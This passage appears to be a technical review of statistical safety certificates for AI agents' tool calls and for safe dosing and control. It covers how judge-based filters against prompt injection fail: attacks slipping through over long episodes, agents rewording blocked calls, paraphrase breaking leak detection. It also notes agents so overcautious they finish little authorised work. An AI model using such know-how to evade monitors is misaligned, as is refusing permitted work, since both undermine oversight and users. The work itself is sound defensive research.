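| One fixed threshold, not calibrated | 2.1% | 32.3% | 6.6% |
| Blocking whole calls | 1.0% | 27.2% | 44.8% |
| Calibration by role | 0.0% | 25.2% | 30.6% |

The fixed threshold stopped nearly as many attacks with about a fifth of the interference, but it has no guarantee. All these figures come from recorded runs, so they do not show how an agent would react to a changed argument.

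The limit for a role also applies to all the role's arguments, attacked or not, so it can be too lenient when attacks are rare. This weakness does not show up in the AgentDojo data, where attackers had targeted 85% to 94% of the target arguments. If a builder instead calibrated on ordinary traffic in which attackers had changed one target in 200, a filter that let every attack through would have a violation rate of 0.5%, well within a 1% limit. Rahman and colleagues offer a version that calibrates only on attacked arguments, as Ray's procedure does with violations, and it is the safer choice in that case.

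The method also relies on correct role labels. In tests with wrong roles assigned to 10% of arguments, 1.9% of targets were violated, and with 30% wrong, 4.5% were violated. Even with perfect labels, the guarantee covers argument values but not which tools the agent calls or in what order.

### When to use an exact rule

A simple filter can enforce a spending cap without a judge. Suppose an agent may transfer at most $500 a day to any one recipient. The filter keeps a running total for each recipient and day, and blocks any transfer that would take the total over $500. After a payment of $350, it blocks one of $200 and permits one of $150. If the recipient, amount and date are reliable, the filter blocks exactly the transfers that would exceed the cap. It needs no examples, and an attacker cannot change its decision by claiming that someone has approved the payment.

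Ray shows that a program can also check such rules before anyone uses them. A rule that no sequence of calls can break is probably a mistake. A program can determine whether a rule has this problem if the rule only adds up amounts and compares them with fixed limits, or forbids emails after the user withdraws access. If the rule language also has two counters that can go down as well as up and be tested for zero, no program can determine this for every rule.

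However, an exact rule is useful only to the extent that it matches what people want. The cap permits a $400 payment to a fraudster and blocks a genuine $600 invoice. Relative to the user's intentions, the rule has misses and false blocks too, and nobody has calibrated them. The same problem arises when people or models turn a written policy into formal rules. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, 2026) reviews several systems that do this. Agent-C followed its formal rules perfectly on retail and airline tasks, while ShieldAgent, which extracts rules from policy documents, recovered 90.1% of the rules. As with Soteria, a system that perfectly enforces its formal rules still doesn't enforce the policy rules missing from them.

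An exact rule is therefore better when the condition depends on the arguments of the call or on records the agent cannot alter, as with amounts, recipients, permissions and numbers of calls. A judge is better when the condition depends on meaning, as with personal data, and the builder has enough labelled violations. With fewer than 19 labelled violations and a target of 5%, the calibrated filter blocks every call, and the practical alternative is to have a person approve each one. That person's decisions can supply the labels for a later calibration.

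Many rules combine both kinds of condition. "Do not send personal data to strangers" becomes easier to enforce if the company keeps a list of approved recipients. The filter can permit every email to an address on the list without consulting the judge, because none of those emails can break the rule. Suppose 95% of emails go to approved addresses, and the judge wrongly blocks 40% of the acceptable emails among the rest. The filter then blocks about 2% of all acceptable emails, compared with 40% if every email went to the judge and its false-block rate stayed the same. The miss rate doesn't change, because every violation still goes to the judge.

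## How steps that are each allowed can add up to harm

A judge that misses only 1% of violations can still let harm through in most long tasks, because every call is another chance of a miss. Let q be the probability that a step is a violation attempt, and β the probability that the filter misses an attempt. A step then causes harm with probability qβ and passes without harm with probability 1 − qβ. If the steps are independent, all H steps of an episode pass without harm with probability (1 − qβ)^H. The probability of at least one miss is therefore

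1 − (1 − qβ)^H

The table uses a miss rate of 1%.

| Steps in the episode | Every step is an attempt | One step in ten is an attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.6% | 1.0% |
| 100 | 63% | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 63% |

False blocks accumulate in the same way. The largest judge in Ray's test on 60 tool calls wrongly blocked 4% of acceptable calls. At that rate, a judge would block at least one acceptable call in 98% of tasks that contain 100 such calls. At a rate of 0.4%, a filter that ended the run at its first block would still cut off 33% of these harmless tasks.

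The formula assumes that steps are independent, but Bensalem and colleagues point out that each of an agent's steps depends on the transcript so far. Dependence can lower the total risk. If the judge always gives the same call the same score, an agent that proposes one call a hundred times has only a 1% chance of getting it through. An agent that rewords the call after every block has a much better chance. Whatever the dependence, the total risk lies between the largest single-step risk and the sum of the step risks.

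Ray's first repair relies on that sum. Holding the miss rate at 0.05% per step keeps the chance of a miss over 100 steps below 5%. But a conformal threshold with a 0.05% target needs at least 1,999 violating examples with no miss. In ScopeJudge, 7.7% of calls are violations, so people would have to label about 26,000 calls to find that many. The threshold would then be the lowest score among the 1,999, so a single violation that the judge scores as harmless could make the filter block almost everything.

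Splitting the target across steps wastes little when every step is an attempt. If each of 100 attempts has an independent 0.05% chance of being missed, the chance of missing at least one is 4.9%. If only one step in ten is an attempt, that chance falls to 0.5%. A builder who could rely on that share would need a miss rate of only 0.5% per step, which takes 199 examples. But the share depends on the agent and on any attackers, and a single hidden instruction can raise it.

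### Calibrating on whole episodes

The better repair is to calibrate on complete runs, so that the 5% applies directly to the chance that a run causes harm. Yu, Partovi Nia and colleagues (2026), in *G-CARB*, describe a procedure for this:

1. Log n complete runs of the agent without a filter, and mark where harm occurred.
2. For each candidate threshold, replay every run up to the first call that scores above the threshold, and stop there.
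3. Count a run as harmful if any harm occurred before that point, even if the agent later repaired it.
4. Choose the highest threshold for which (harmful runs + 1)/(n + 1) is at most the target.

Suppose there are 99 logged runs and the target is 5%.

| Threshold | Runs with harm before the stop | Corrected rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 2 | 3% |
| 0.5 | 4 | 5% |
| 0.7 | 9 | 10% |

The procedure picks 0.5. At this target it needs at least 19 runs, however long the runs are. Ray proves a similar result, and *ToolChain-CRC* (Opoku and Banahene, 2026) gives a version for agents that search documents and use tools. In all three, the steps within a run may depend on each other in any way, but the logged and future runs must be exchangeable as wholes. Ray notes that this is a stronger requirement than exchangeability of single steps.

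The limit, like calibration by role, can be too lenient when attacks are rare. If only 3% of runs contain a violation attempt, a filter that permits everything meets the 5% target, so calibrating only on runs that contain an attempt is safer.

It also matters whether the builder averages harm over steps or over runs. A run of 100 steps with one harmful step has a harmful-step rate of 1%. If one run in five is like this and the rest are harmless, a 1% limit on that rate never stops anything, yet 20% of runs cause harm. Yu and colleagues tested this on AgentDojo with 984 logged runs from each of two 14-billion-parameter agents. A filter calibrated on the harmful-step rate met its target, but in three of the four settings they report, the share of harmful runs was the same as with no filter, at 13.3%, 13.3% and 22.5%. Filters calibrated on whole runs kept the average share of harmful runs within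 the target, but at strict targets they did so by stopping almost every run, especially with one of the agents. The harm labels came from fixed rules that nobody had independently audited for errors.

Opoku and Banahene combine the risk scores of a run's steps into one number, 1 − (1 − S₁)(1 − S₂)…, and accept the run if this number is low enough. Ten steps that each score 0.05 give 0.40, so many slightly doubtful steps can lead to a rejection. This works for an agent that writes a report, because a person can discard the report at the end. An agent that sends emails needs the method's other component, an alarm that can stop the run partway, because a rejection at the end comes after the emails are sent.

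All these methods set the threshold before the agent is used. In *Conformal Selective Acting*, Khosravi and Huo (2026) consider a model that keeps learning from its own results, so that old examples stop being representative. Methods that adjust the threshold during use control only the long-run average, which allows a very bad month if later months make up for it. An earlier method has a guarantee that holds at every moment, but it counts errors as a share of all cases, so a system that rarely acts can meet the limit even if it is often wrong when it does. Khosravi and Huo limit the error rate among the cases in which the system acts. Their method keeps a running statistic for each candidate threshold, much like the quantity M_n in the proof for linear costs, so its guarantee also holds at every moment.

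### Why a confidence set does not need splitting

A learner with linear costs doesn't need to divide its failure probability among the steps, because all its certificates depend on the same claim, that the true weights lie inside the confidence ellipsoid. In *Provably Efficient RL under Episode-Wise Safety in Constrained MDPs*, Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) prove a guarantee of the same form, that the policies in all rounds are safe together with probability at least 1 − δ.

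A judge can make a new error on each call, so a thousand correct scores do not guarantee that the next will be correct. Similarly, if realised costs have a 5% chance of exceeding the limit in each round, the chance of at least one excess in 100 independent rounds is 99.4%.

When a system relies on several certificates, their failure probabilities can add up. Bensalem and colleagues give the general rule for three layers of checks. If each layer holds with probability 99%, all three hold with probability at least 97%, even if their failures are not independent. To guarantee 95% overall by this rule, each layer must hold with probability of about 98.3%.

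### Harm in the total

Even if the filter makes no mistakes, the steps it permits can add up to harm. Kitamura and colleagues give the example of a drone, which can use a lot of energy for a short time but must not empty its battery. Suppose a per-step limit allows each manoeuvre to use up to 10% of the battery. Twelve manoeuvres that use 9% each would need 108%, so the drone would run out of power and fall without breaking the limit. The limit also forbids a single climb that uses 15%, which may be harmless.

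The remedy is to limit the expected total cost of each episode. Kitamura and colleagues do this for linear MDPs with an algorithm that needs a known safe policy and its initial safety margin. The algorithm runs the safe policy whenever its estimate of that policy's cost is too uncertain. Otherwise, it picks the policy with the highest optimistic reward estimate among those whose pessimistic estimate of total cost meets the limit. In the simpler case of one step per episode, they prove that the number of rounds spent on the safe policy grows only logarithmically.

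Limiting the total is harder than limiting each step. The regret bound for limiting the total is larger than the one Roknilamouki and colleagues prove for per-step limits by a factor of dH², which is 500 for five features and ten steps. Both are upper bounds, so the real difference in reward may be much smaller. The limit applies to the expected total, so an unlucky flight could still empty the battery.

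For tool calls, a filter can often track the exact total, as with the cap of $500 a day for each recipient. Under that cap, the agent could still send $450 to each of twenty recipients in one day, or $500 to one recipient every day for a month. Each way of splitting the money needs its own counter, such as one for the daily total across all recipients and one for each recipient's monthly total.

### Harm in the order or combination of steps

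Harm can also come from the order of steps, even when nothing accumulates. Deleting a file is harmless after backing it up but not before. *SEAM* (2026) collects computer tasks in which the instruction and the contents of each screen are harmless on their own, but acting on them together harms the user. For example, one application might show that the user is allergic to nuts, and another that a cake contains them. The risky step is a single irreversible confirmation at the end of a task of ten to twelve steps. Each task also has a version with one fact changed to make the action safe, which helps identify agents that refuse everything.

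Yu and colleagues describe a leak in which an agent reads a private certificate, copies one field into a note, and later emails the note outside the organisation. The agent is allowed to read the certificate, write the note and send email. If the filter scores the email without the earlier steps, the email can look exactly like a harmless one.

They calculate how much a filter must block if it cannot tell harmful emails from harmless ones. Let p be the share of these emails that would leak, and α the highest permitted share of runs that end in a leak. The filter must block at least 1 − α/p of the harmless emails. If 20% would leak and the limit is 5%, it must block at least 75% of the harmless emails.

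Showing the judge the whole history is a possible solution, but unrelated private records can then make a harmless call look dangerous. Yu and colleagues select only the records on a path from a private source to the proposed call. They link two steps when, for example, both contain the same identifier or the later one repeats exact text from the earlier one. They built test cases that mixed harmful chains with unrelated work. With a 10% target, all their whole-run filters stopped every leak. The filter that saw only the current call also stopped harmless emails without private data, and the one that saw the whole history stopped some runs at unrelated harmless steps. The filter that saw only the connected records made neither error.

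The advantage did not appear in the AgentDojo runs, where a random selection of the same number of records worked about as well. The links are also easy to break. When Yu and colleagues removed both the identifiers and the exact text from their constructed cases, the filter prevented no more harm than having no filter. If an agent paraphrased the certificate before emailing it, the effect would be similar.

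### Rules that a filter can and cannot enforce

Many rules about totals and order need no judge, because the filter only has to remember a few facts.

| Rule | What the filter remembers | What it blocks |
|---|---|---|
| At most ten emails an hour | The number sent this hour | The eleventh email |
| No access to an account before login | Who has logged in | Access by anyone else |
| No emails after the user withdraws permission | Whether the user has withdrawn it | Every later email |
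| At most one refund per order | Which orders have had a refund | The second refund |

A filter enforces a rule perfectly if it prevents every violation and never interferes with a run that obeys the rule. According to Ray, this is possible exactly when every violation has a first call that breaks the rule beyond repair and the filter can recognise that call from what it has stored. The filter then blocks that call and permits everything before it. Every rule in the table meets these conditions.

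*LEANGUARD* provides a small language for such rules. A rule can require that something was true at the previous event, that something happened at least once before, or that a condition has held ever since some event. The builder can restrict each requirement to one customer or one order, so that a login by one customer does not unlock another's account. The filter also records a call before the tool runs, so if a payment service fails to reply, the agent can't repeat the payment while the first outcome is unknown.

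The order of steps often matters in practice. In simulated customer service with five Qwen models, the LEANGUARD filter stopped 1,702 tool calls. Of these, 411 lacked a required earlier step, usually because the agent had not identified the customer or read the record. However, 164 of the 411 broke no rules except two that are stricter than the benchmark's own policy. Without the filter, the agents carried out at least 33 forbidden calls that changed data, compared with none when it was on.

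The rule that every payment must eventually be followed by a confirmation does not meet Ray's condition. The filter has to allow the payment because a confirmation may still follow. If the agent then does nothing more, the payment has already gone through without a confirmation, and the filter has no further call to block.

Older theory describes a monitor that can enforce this rule by holding the payment back until the confirmation arrives, which works only if the payment can wait. A builder can make waiting possible by splitting the tool into one call that drafts a payment and another that releases it. Any violation of the rule "never release a payment without a confirmation" then happens at a specific step, so an ordinary filter can enforce it. If the payment can't wait, the filter can at least refuse a second payment until the first is confirmed, so that no more than one is ever unconfirmed.

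### How blocking changes what the agent proposes next

After a block, an agent may give up, find a safe route or try something worse, and it is impossible to tell which from logs recorded without a filter. Ray proves this with two hypothetical systems in which a run has at most two calls and the judge gives every call the same score. In both systems, 20% of first calls are violations, and the second call is harmless if the first is permitted, so their logs without a filter look identical. If a filter blocks the first call, the agent's next proposed call is harmless in system A but a violation 20% of the time in system B.

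To rule out all harm, the filter must block the first call in system A and the first two calls in system B. It then blocks an average of 0.8 acceptable calls per run in system A and 1.6 in system B. The builder cannot determine from the logs and the judge's scores which system they have.

Ray then measured the effect by running a real agent loop on AgentDojo, with 949 episodes in each condition. The agent was a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, and attackers had planted instructions in the material it read. One filter used a 3-billion-parameter judge and blocked any call that scored 0.5 or more. The other used a 7-billion-parameter judge with a threshold of 0.7.

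| Filter | Calls blocked | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 4.7% | 25.4% |
| 7-billion judge | 12% | 3.2% | 24.3% |
| 3-billion judge | 78% | 0.4% | 18.0% |

The strict filter prevented nine tenths of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded, but it blocked more than three quarters of all calls. It reduced task completion most in the office tasks, from 26.4% to 16.3%, even though no attack succeeded there without a filter. The reduction with the lenient filter could be due to chance.

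Ray also repeated the 389 tasks in which attacks could succeed. Without any filter, 45 attacks succeeded the first time and 38 the second. Five attacks succeeded only with the strict filter on, which Ray takes as proof that blocking led the agent into different attacks. That is plausible, but some of the five may be due to ordinary variation between runs. The lenient filter prevented only a few more attacks than it seemed to create, and that difference could also be chance.

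Models also react very differently to the same refusal. *Search Engines Never Say No* (2026) gave agents questions that had no answer in the available documents and a search tool that could refuse to return irrelevant results. Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-32B and Claude Haiku 4.5 declined to answer 24.4% of these questions without the refusal and 83.7% with it. For Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5, the share rose only from 1.4% to 3.2%, although an instruction in the prompt raised it to 17.3%. These refusals concerned missing information, not safety, but they show that a builder cannot assume a new model will respond to blocks as the old one did.

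Yu and colleagues prove that, for calibration on whole runs, replaying old logs gives the right answer if the filter stays silent until its first rejection and then ends the run. If the filter warns the agent or lets it try again, the builder needs new runs with the filter on. The calibration formula also assumes that a stricter threshold never causes more harm, which may be false if a block can push the agent towards a different attack. A simpler method is to fix the threshold and then test it on new runs. As with single violations, 59 runs without harm are enough for 95% confidence that the harm rate is below 5%. Testing five thresholds with 95% confidence in all the results together takes 90 runs without harm for each threshold.

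### What a filter gains by remembering its own blocks

A filter can do better if it takes into account what it has already blocked. Ray shows this in a small model where every probability is known. The first proposal gets a high score 40% of the time, and 80% of these are violations. The other 60% get a low score, and 20% of them are violations. If the filter permits the call, the run ends. If it blocks the call, the agent makes a second proposal. The second proposal always gets the same low score, but it is a violation 60% of the time if the first score was high and only 2% if it was low.

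The aim is to keep the chance of harm at or below 5% while blocking as few acceptable proposals as possible. The best policy depends on what the filter may use.

| What the filter uses | Best policy | Acceptable proposals blocked per run |
|---|---|---|
| The current score only | Block everything in 86% of runs, and only high scores in the rest | 1.137 |
| The score and the step number | Block high scores and all second proposals, and also block low first scores in 58% of runs | 0.863 |
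| The full history | Block high scores and whatever follows them. Block low first scores in 65% of runs, but permit the second proposal | 0.551 |

Storing the first score cuts the cost by about half, because the filter can then distinguish an agent that is correcting itself from one that is trying again to break the rule. The judge cannot make this distinction, because the second proposal looks the same in both cases. In a real system, the builder would have to estimate the probabilities from runs that include blocked proposals.

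The builder can also try to influence the second proposal. *AgentVisor* (2026) returns a structured explanation after a block, which gives the rule the call broke, the conditions a new call must meet and the part of the user's goal that is still permitted. The agent then revises the call once.

For numeric rules, software can find a permitted replacement for a blocked call itself. If an account has spent 60 units of a 100-unit budget and the agent proposes to spend 70 more, LEANGUARD's search can reduce the amount to 40, when the task allows a smaller sum, and prove that the policy permits the new call. In a replay of 252 calls blocked because of their argument values, the search found a provably permitted version of 88, typically in 2 milliseconds. The live filter did not yet use this search, so the replay does not show how many more tasks the agents would have finished.

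Yang and colleagues intervene earlier, using a 14-billion-parameter model they trained to edit the agent's written reasoning before the agent chooses its next call. The table shows the effect on GPT-5.5 for authorised tasks that look risky and forbidden tasks that look routine.

| Added to GPT-5.5 | Authorised tasks completed | Forbidden tasks handled safely |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 28.7% | 99.5% |
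| A generated program that checks tool calls | 18.2% | 99.9% |
| The editing model before training | 46.7% | 87.6% |
| The editing model after training | 57.8% | 99.5% |

Blocking calls made an overcautious agent finish less of its authorised work, while correcting its reasoning doubled the amount it finished. But the correction does not guarantee safety, and it lowered GPT-5.5's safety score from 99.4% to 95.5% across all four kinds of task in the benchmark, including openly harmful and openly harmless ones. The agent therefore still needs a filter on its calls.

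## Testing the assumptions behind a certificate

The certificates for doses, tool calls and judges depend on assumptions that someone entered into the calculation as numbers, lists or labels. An evaluator can check these assumptions one at a time in a finished system. For each, it helps to know what goes wrong if it is false, how the failure would show, and which test could find it.

### The cost model has the right shape

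Suppose a builder assumes that cost rises in proportion to the dose, but it really rises with the square of the dose. Both models give an expected cost of 0.15 at a dose of 0.30. After 1,000 patients at that dose, the linear model certifies doses up to 0.47, where the real cost is 0.37, above the cost limit of 0.30. Treating more patients at 0.30 narrows the interval around the wrong line and raises the highest certified dose towards 0.60, where the real cost is twice the limit.

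The measurements at 0.30 fit the linear model perfectly, so the error shows only at other doses. A builder can look for it at an intermediate dose such as 0.40, where the real cost is 0.27 but the line predicts 0.20. About 220 patients at that dose would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. It is a good sign if the system raised its doses in steps and someone compared the costs at each step with the model's earlier predictions, because a system that jumped straight to the certified limit never had this check.

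In Gaussian-process methods, the kernel determines what shapes the cost function can take. According to *Kernel-Based Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), if the kernel is too simple, the guarantee holds only for the best approximation of the system that the kernel allows. Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024) point out in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* that even with the right family of kernels, a wrong length scale, the distance over which the model treats costs as related, can exclude the true function.

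### The bound on the cost function is large enough

In the one-drug example, the known bound S on the cost weight is 1 and the true weight is 0.5. If the builder had guessed a bound of 0.4, the first patient could have received a dose of 0.75, with an expected cost of 0.375. After about 270 patients at that dose, the whole confidence interval would lie above 0.4, so no weight would fit both the interval and the guessed bound. A system should treat an empty confidence set as an alarm and stop, but by then about 270 patients would have received a dose over the limit.

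Gaussian-process methods need a bound on the cost function's norm, which is harder to guess. Fiedler and colleagues tested how a bad guess affects SafeOpt. They generated 100 random functions with a norm of 10 and ran the algorithm 10,000 times on each, with 20 experiments per run. They set the failure probability at 1%.

| Setting | Runs with an unsafe experiment, average | Same, for the worst function | Runs that could not start exploring |
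|---|---|---|---|
| Rule of thumb: twice the standard deviation | 3.95% | 28.6% | 1.9% |
| Norm guessed as 2.5 | 0.86% | 13.4% | 3.2% |
| True norm of 10 | 0% | 0% | 30.4% |
| Norm guessed as 20 | 0% | 0% | 68.3% |
| Lipschitz bound instead of a norm | 0% | 0% | 0.02% |

With the norm guessed as 2.5, the average failure rate over many functions was below the guaranteed limit of 1%, so a test based on that average would have passed the system. But the guarantee is supposed to hold for the one function the builder faces, and on the worst function the failure rate was 13 times the limit. Guessing a high norm is safe but often leaves the learner stuck at its starting point. Fiedler and colleagues reported in 2024 that every SafeOpt implementation they knew of used a rule of thumb like the one in the first row.

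The last row is their repair, LoSBO. It certifies an action if

measured cost of a tested action + E + L × distance ≤ τ

where E is the largest possible measurement error and L the Lipschitz constant. If both numbers are right, LoSBO never takes an unsafe action, whatever the Gaussian process predicts. Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025), in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, argue that engineers can derive a Lipschitz constant from physics or a detailed simulation, while nobody yet knows how to turn such knowledge into a norm bound.

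Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues (2025) reply in *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* that E and L are also unknown, and that a Lipschitz constant is about as hard to estimate as a norm. They describe a system that multiplies its deviation from a target by a fixed factor at every step. Over 1,000 steps, a deviation shrinks almost to zero with a factor of 0.99 but grows about 21,000-fold with a factor of 1.01. The cost can therefore be almost flat across the safe region and rise steeply just outside it, and measurements taken inside don't reveal the rise.

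Their alternative estimates the norm from data. The method generates 1,000 random functions that agree with the measurements and uses a value near the top of the range of their norms as the bound. In 200 tests the bound was too low twice, well within the 10% that the settings allowed. However, the theorem assumes that the true function is drawn from the same distribution as the generated ones, so the builder has to trust that distribution instead of guessing the bound.

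The disagreement remains open. *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (2026) notes that safe methods still need the right kernel and a known or estimated norm bound, and that finding a Lipschitz bound is not trivial either. Someone evaluating a finished system can at least check where the bound came from and recalculate the certified set with the bound doubled. If the set shrinks to the starting actions, the system's performance depends on the chosen bound.

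### The noise is no heavier than assumed

Suppose the builder set R, the spread of the noise, to 0.3, but the real standard deviation is 0.6. After 100 patients at a dose of 0.30, the interval of ±0.39 extends slightly less than two standard errors on each side. It misses the true weight about 5% of the time at that single look, although 5% was meant to be the chance of any miss during the whole run.

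The noise assumption can be checked against the errors left over after fitting the model. If the noise is normal with a standard deviation of 0.3, a measurement misses the fitted cost by more than 1.2 about once in 16,000 times, so one such miss among 100 patients is strong evidence against the assumption. Plotting the errors against the dose also shows whether the noise grows with the dose. Neither check is likely to find rare, large costs. An event with a probability of one in a thousand has a 90% chance of not appearing in 100 measurements, so the builder needs outside knowledge, such as the largest payment an account permits.

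*Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming* (Tokmak, Schön and Baumann, 2025) replaces R with a model of the noise. In each round, the method draws simulated noise values from the model and uses the largest as its bound. With the paper's settings and one function to learn, it needs 71 draws in the first round and 171 in the 200th. In a simulation whose noise had heavy tails and grew with the action, the standard method made unsafe experiments and the new one did not.

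That comparison is unfair because the standard method used a noise parameter R of 0.00001, thousands of times too small for most actions, while the new method sampled from the true noise distribution. It shows the harm caused by a badly wrong noise parameter more than the effect of heavy tails. Anyone using the new method in practice would first have to find the noise distribution.

### The costs do not drift

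A confidence set built from all past data gives the oldest and newest measurements equal weight. Suppose 1,000 patients have taken a dose of 0.30 when a change in manufacturing raises the true cost weight from 0.5 to 0.7. The highest certified dose, 0.47, now has an expected cost of 0.33. If the learner keeps giving the highest certified dose, the old data outweigh the new for so long that more than 500 patients exceed the cost limit before the certified dose is safe again. A learner that intersects successive confidence sets does not lower the dose until the intersection is empty.

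A simple test detects the change much sooner by comparing the latest costs with predictions made only from older data. For the first 100 patients after the change, the average cost is about 0.09 above the prediction, which is nearly three standard errors. A finished system should run this comparison continuously and have a rule for what to do when the costs no longer match the predictions, such as returning to the safe starting action. That action needs its own check, since drift can make it unsafe too.

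Some methods build the drift into the model. *Towards safe control parameter tuning in distributed multi-agent systems* (2025) uses a kernel that relates costs across time as well as across actions, so older measurements can get less weight than recent ones. The method still requires a known norm bound, which must also cover how fast the costs change.

*Runtime Safety through Adaptive Shielding* (Kwon, Topcu and colleagues, 2025) addresses hidden conditions that differ between episodes, such as a robot's weight or the friction of the floor. Its shield estimates the current conditions from the latest movements, predicts where each proposed action would lead, and removes actions that come too close to an obstacle. The safety margin widens when recent predictions have been poor. The limit on unsafe steps applies to their long-run average rate, so several could still occur close together. *A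 Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (Kushwaha and Biron, 2025) lists validity under changed conditions as an open problem for certificates based on Lyapunov functions, a standard tool for proving that a system stays stable.

Drift in tool calls usually comes from software updates. Baheri and Wei say that their certificate carries over to a new model only if the environment, the interface, the permissions, the abstract state and the notion of harm stay the same. If an update makes "delete" skip the recycle bin, the old logs no longer show what the tool does. The most useful evidence is a dated list of changes to the tools, with a note on whether anyone recertified the shield after each one.

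### The labels measure the harm

If the recorded cost is a blood marker and the drug slowly damages the liver, every certificate may be correct about the marker while patients come to harm. Checking the cost data cannot reveal this, because the data contain nothing about the liver. For at least a sample of certified actions, the builder needs a second measurement that is closer to the real harm, even if it is slow or expensive. A single serious harm after an action with a low recorded cost is a reason to re-examine how the cost is defined.

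The labels used to calibrate a judge come from people, and Ray cites work that found only moderate agreement among people who annotate risk. Suppose the labellers recognise 80% of violations, and the calibrated judge misses 5% of those and half of the rest. Its real miss rate is then 14%, even though the calibration was done correctly. One test is to have a second group label a sample without seeing the first group's answers. Frequent disagreement is a clear sign that the labels are unreliable, but agreement is weaker evidence that they are sound, since two groups with the same instructions can overlook the same harm.

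### The certificate holds across fresh datasets

The 95% confidence in a certificate refers to the random draw of the data, so one dataset is not enough to test it. Baheri and Wei drew 100 independent sets of logs from their simulated grid, built a new shield from each, and calculated each shield's true worst-case risk. The risk budget was 0.10.

| Logged episodes per dataset | Average certified risk | Average true worst-case risk | Datasets where the true risk was within both certificate and budget |
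|---|---|---|---|
| 2,500 | 0.076 | 0.002 | 100 of 100 |
| 12,000 | 0.074 | 0.008 | 100 of 100 |

The true risk is higher with more data because narrower confidence sets let the shield permit more calls. The certificate is 38 times the true risk with the smaller datasets and 9 times with the larger ones.

The check shows that the mathematics and the code work, but it does not test the assumptions about states and outcomes, which are true by construction on the grid. A builder with a real system can run the same check in a simulator that uses the estimated probabilities as the true ones. Repeating the check with one assumption deliberately broken, for example with an outcome that is missing from the declared lists, shows how far the true risk then rises above the certificate.

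### The abstract state leaves nothing out

The log-based shield assumes that the abstract state and the type of call determine the probabilities of what happens next. If the builder leaves a relevant fact out of the abstract state, one state covers both safe and dangerous situations, and the logged frequencies average over both. The agent reads the whole transcript, so it may make the call mostly in the dangerous situations, and the real risk can then exceed the certified risk.

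If history still helps to predict the next state, the abstract state omits something. Baheri and Wei test for this by grouping the logged calls in each row by the preceding abstract state. They then compare the groups' outcomes using a statistical test that holds the expected share of false alarms among flagged rows at 5%. The test flagged none of 160 rows on the grid and none of 15 in the simulated file system. When they deleted the fact recording whether the user had confirmed the change, it flagged four of seven rows.

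Passing this test proves little. The test can examine only rows with enough data. In the file system, that was 15 rows, although the shield could forbid any of 96 pairs of state and call. The dangerous calls were absent from the logs, so the test could not check them. It also takes only one earlier state into account. When Baheri and Wei grouped by the previous call as well, the largest difference in the defective version rose from 0.18 to 0.63, but the test flagged only two rows, and on the grid no row still had enough data to test. Catching one defect does not show how many others the test would miss. A builder who adds a fact after a failed test also needs new logs for the certificate, because the old ones have influenced the choice of facts.

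Baheri and Wei also calculate the price of a small failure. Let η be the largest difference between the outcome probabilities after any two histories that share an abstract state, measured as the sum of the absolute differences. Widening every confidence set by η restores the guarantee, provided the lists of possible outcomes are complete, and for a task of T calls it raises the certified risk by at most

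Tη/2

The file-system task allows 10 calls, and the largest difference measured there was 0.08. Using that value as η would add as much as 0.40 to the certified risk, eight times the budget of 0.05. To keep the addition within 0.01, η would have to be at most 0.002. Logs of this size are not enough to confirm such a small value, since randomly shuffling the history labels produced differences of up to 0.20. The builder therefore has to justify a small η from the way the software works.

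### New violations resemble the calibration examples

Conformal calibration guarantees a miss rate only for violations that come from the same source as the calibration examples. If a company calibrates a judge to a 5% miss rate on its sales team's emails and then uses it on the legal department's, that guarantee no longer applies. The judge's scores still look normal, so they may not reveal the change.

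New labels can show whether violations still come from the same source as before. If they do, a new violation is equally likely to score above or below the median of the old ones. Suppose the builder has 400 old violations and collects 40 new ones, of which 28 score below the old median. Chance alone would put 28 or more below it only about once in a hundred times, so the new violations are probably harder for the judge to recognise. At the 7.7% violation rate found in ScopeJudge, collecting 40 violations means labelling about 520 calls.

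The sample must include calls that the judge permitted, because a company that reviews only blocked calls will find false blocks but no misses. An attacker who alters inputs can also raise the miss rate above the calibrated level.

### Zero failures in n trials

Tests often produce no failures. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)^n. This falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, because ln 0.05 is about −3. So if n trials produce no failures, the rate is below about 3/n at 95% confidence.

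Each of Baheri and Wei's controllers ran 150 episodes behind the shield, which puts the upper limit on its failure rate at 2%. A system that failed 2% of the time would cause harm about 200 times in 10,000 tasks. The same reasoning applied to the 100 fresh datasets shows that the certificate fails in fewer than about 3% of datasets, which is consistent with the promised 5%.

A tester should count only the trials in which the failure could have happened. Of the 150 episodes, 39 contained a hidden instruction. For a model that is dangerous only when it encounters one, the evidence is 39 episodes without harm, and the upper limit on the rate of harm in such episodes is between 7% and 8%.

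Pooling has a similar weakness. The pooled limit for the seven controllers was 0.29%, but their average failure rate would also be 0.29% if one failed 2% of the time and the other six never failed, so the worst controller's failure rate could be well above the pooled limit.

The rule also assumes that the check catches every failure. If it catches only 80%, 150 clean trials count as only 120. Repeating an identical task with a model that always gives the same answer adds less evidence than running a new task. With one failure, the limit rises to about 4.7/n, or 3.1% for 150 trials. If the builder then repairs the system and tests it again, the count restarts from zero because the earlier trials tested a different system.

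### What a report should state

Ray proposes a minimum standard for reports on filters for tool calls:

- the language in which the rules are written, the facts that software can determine exactly, and the records that the filter trusts;
- the target miss rate and false-block rate, not only an AUC;
- whether the agent can see that the filter has blocked a call, with runs of the same tasks with and without the filter to show how its behaviour changes;
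- the source of the calibration examples, the reason for expecting new cases to resemble them, and any allowance for inputs that an attacker has altered.

The tests above suggest some further items, which apply to dosing systems as much as to agents:

- where each constant came from, including the noise figure and the bound on the cost function, and what happens to the certified set when each one is doubled;
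- when the data were collected, and which changes to the system would make the certificate void;
- for a certificate built from logs, the complete lists of possible outcomes, and the rows that had too few observations;
- who decided what counts as harm, and how often independent labellers disagreed;
- the number of trials, the number of failures, and the number of trials that contained the danger.
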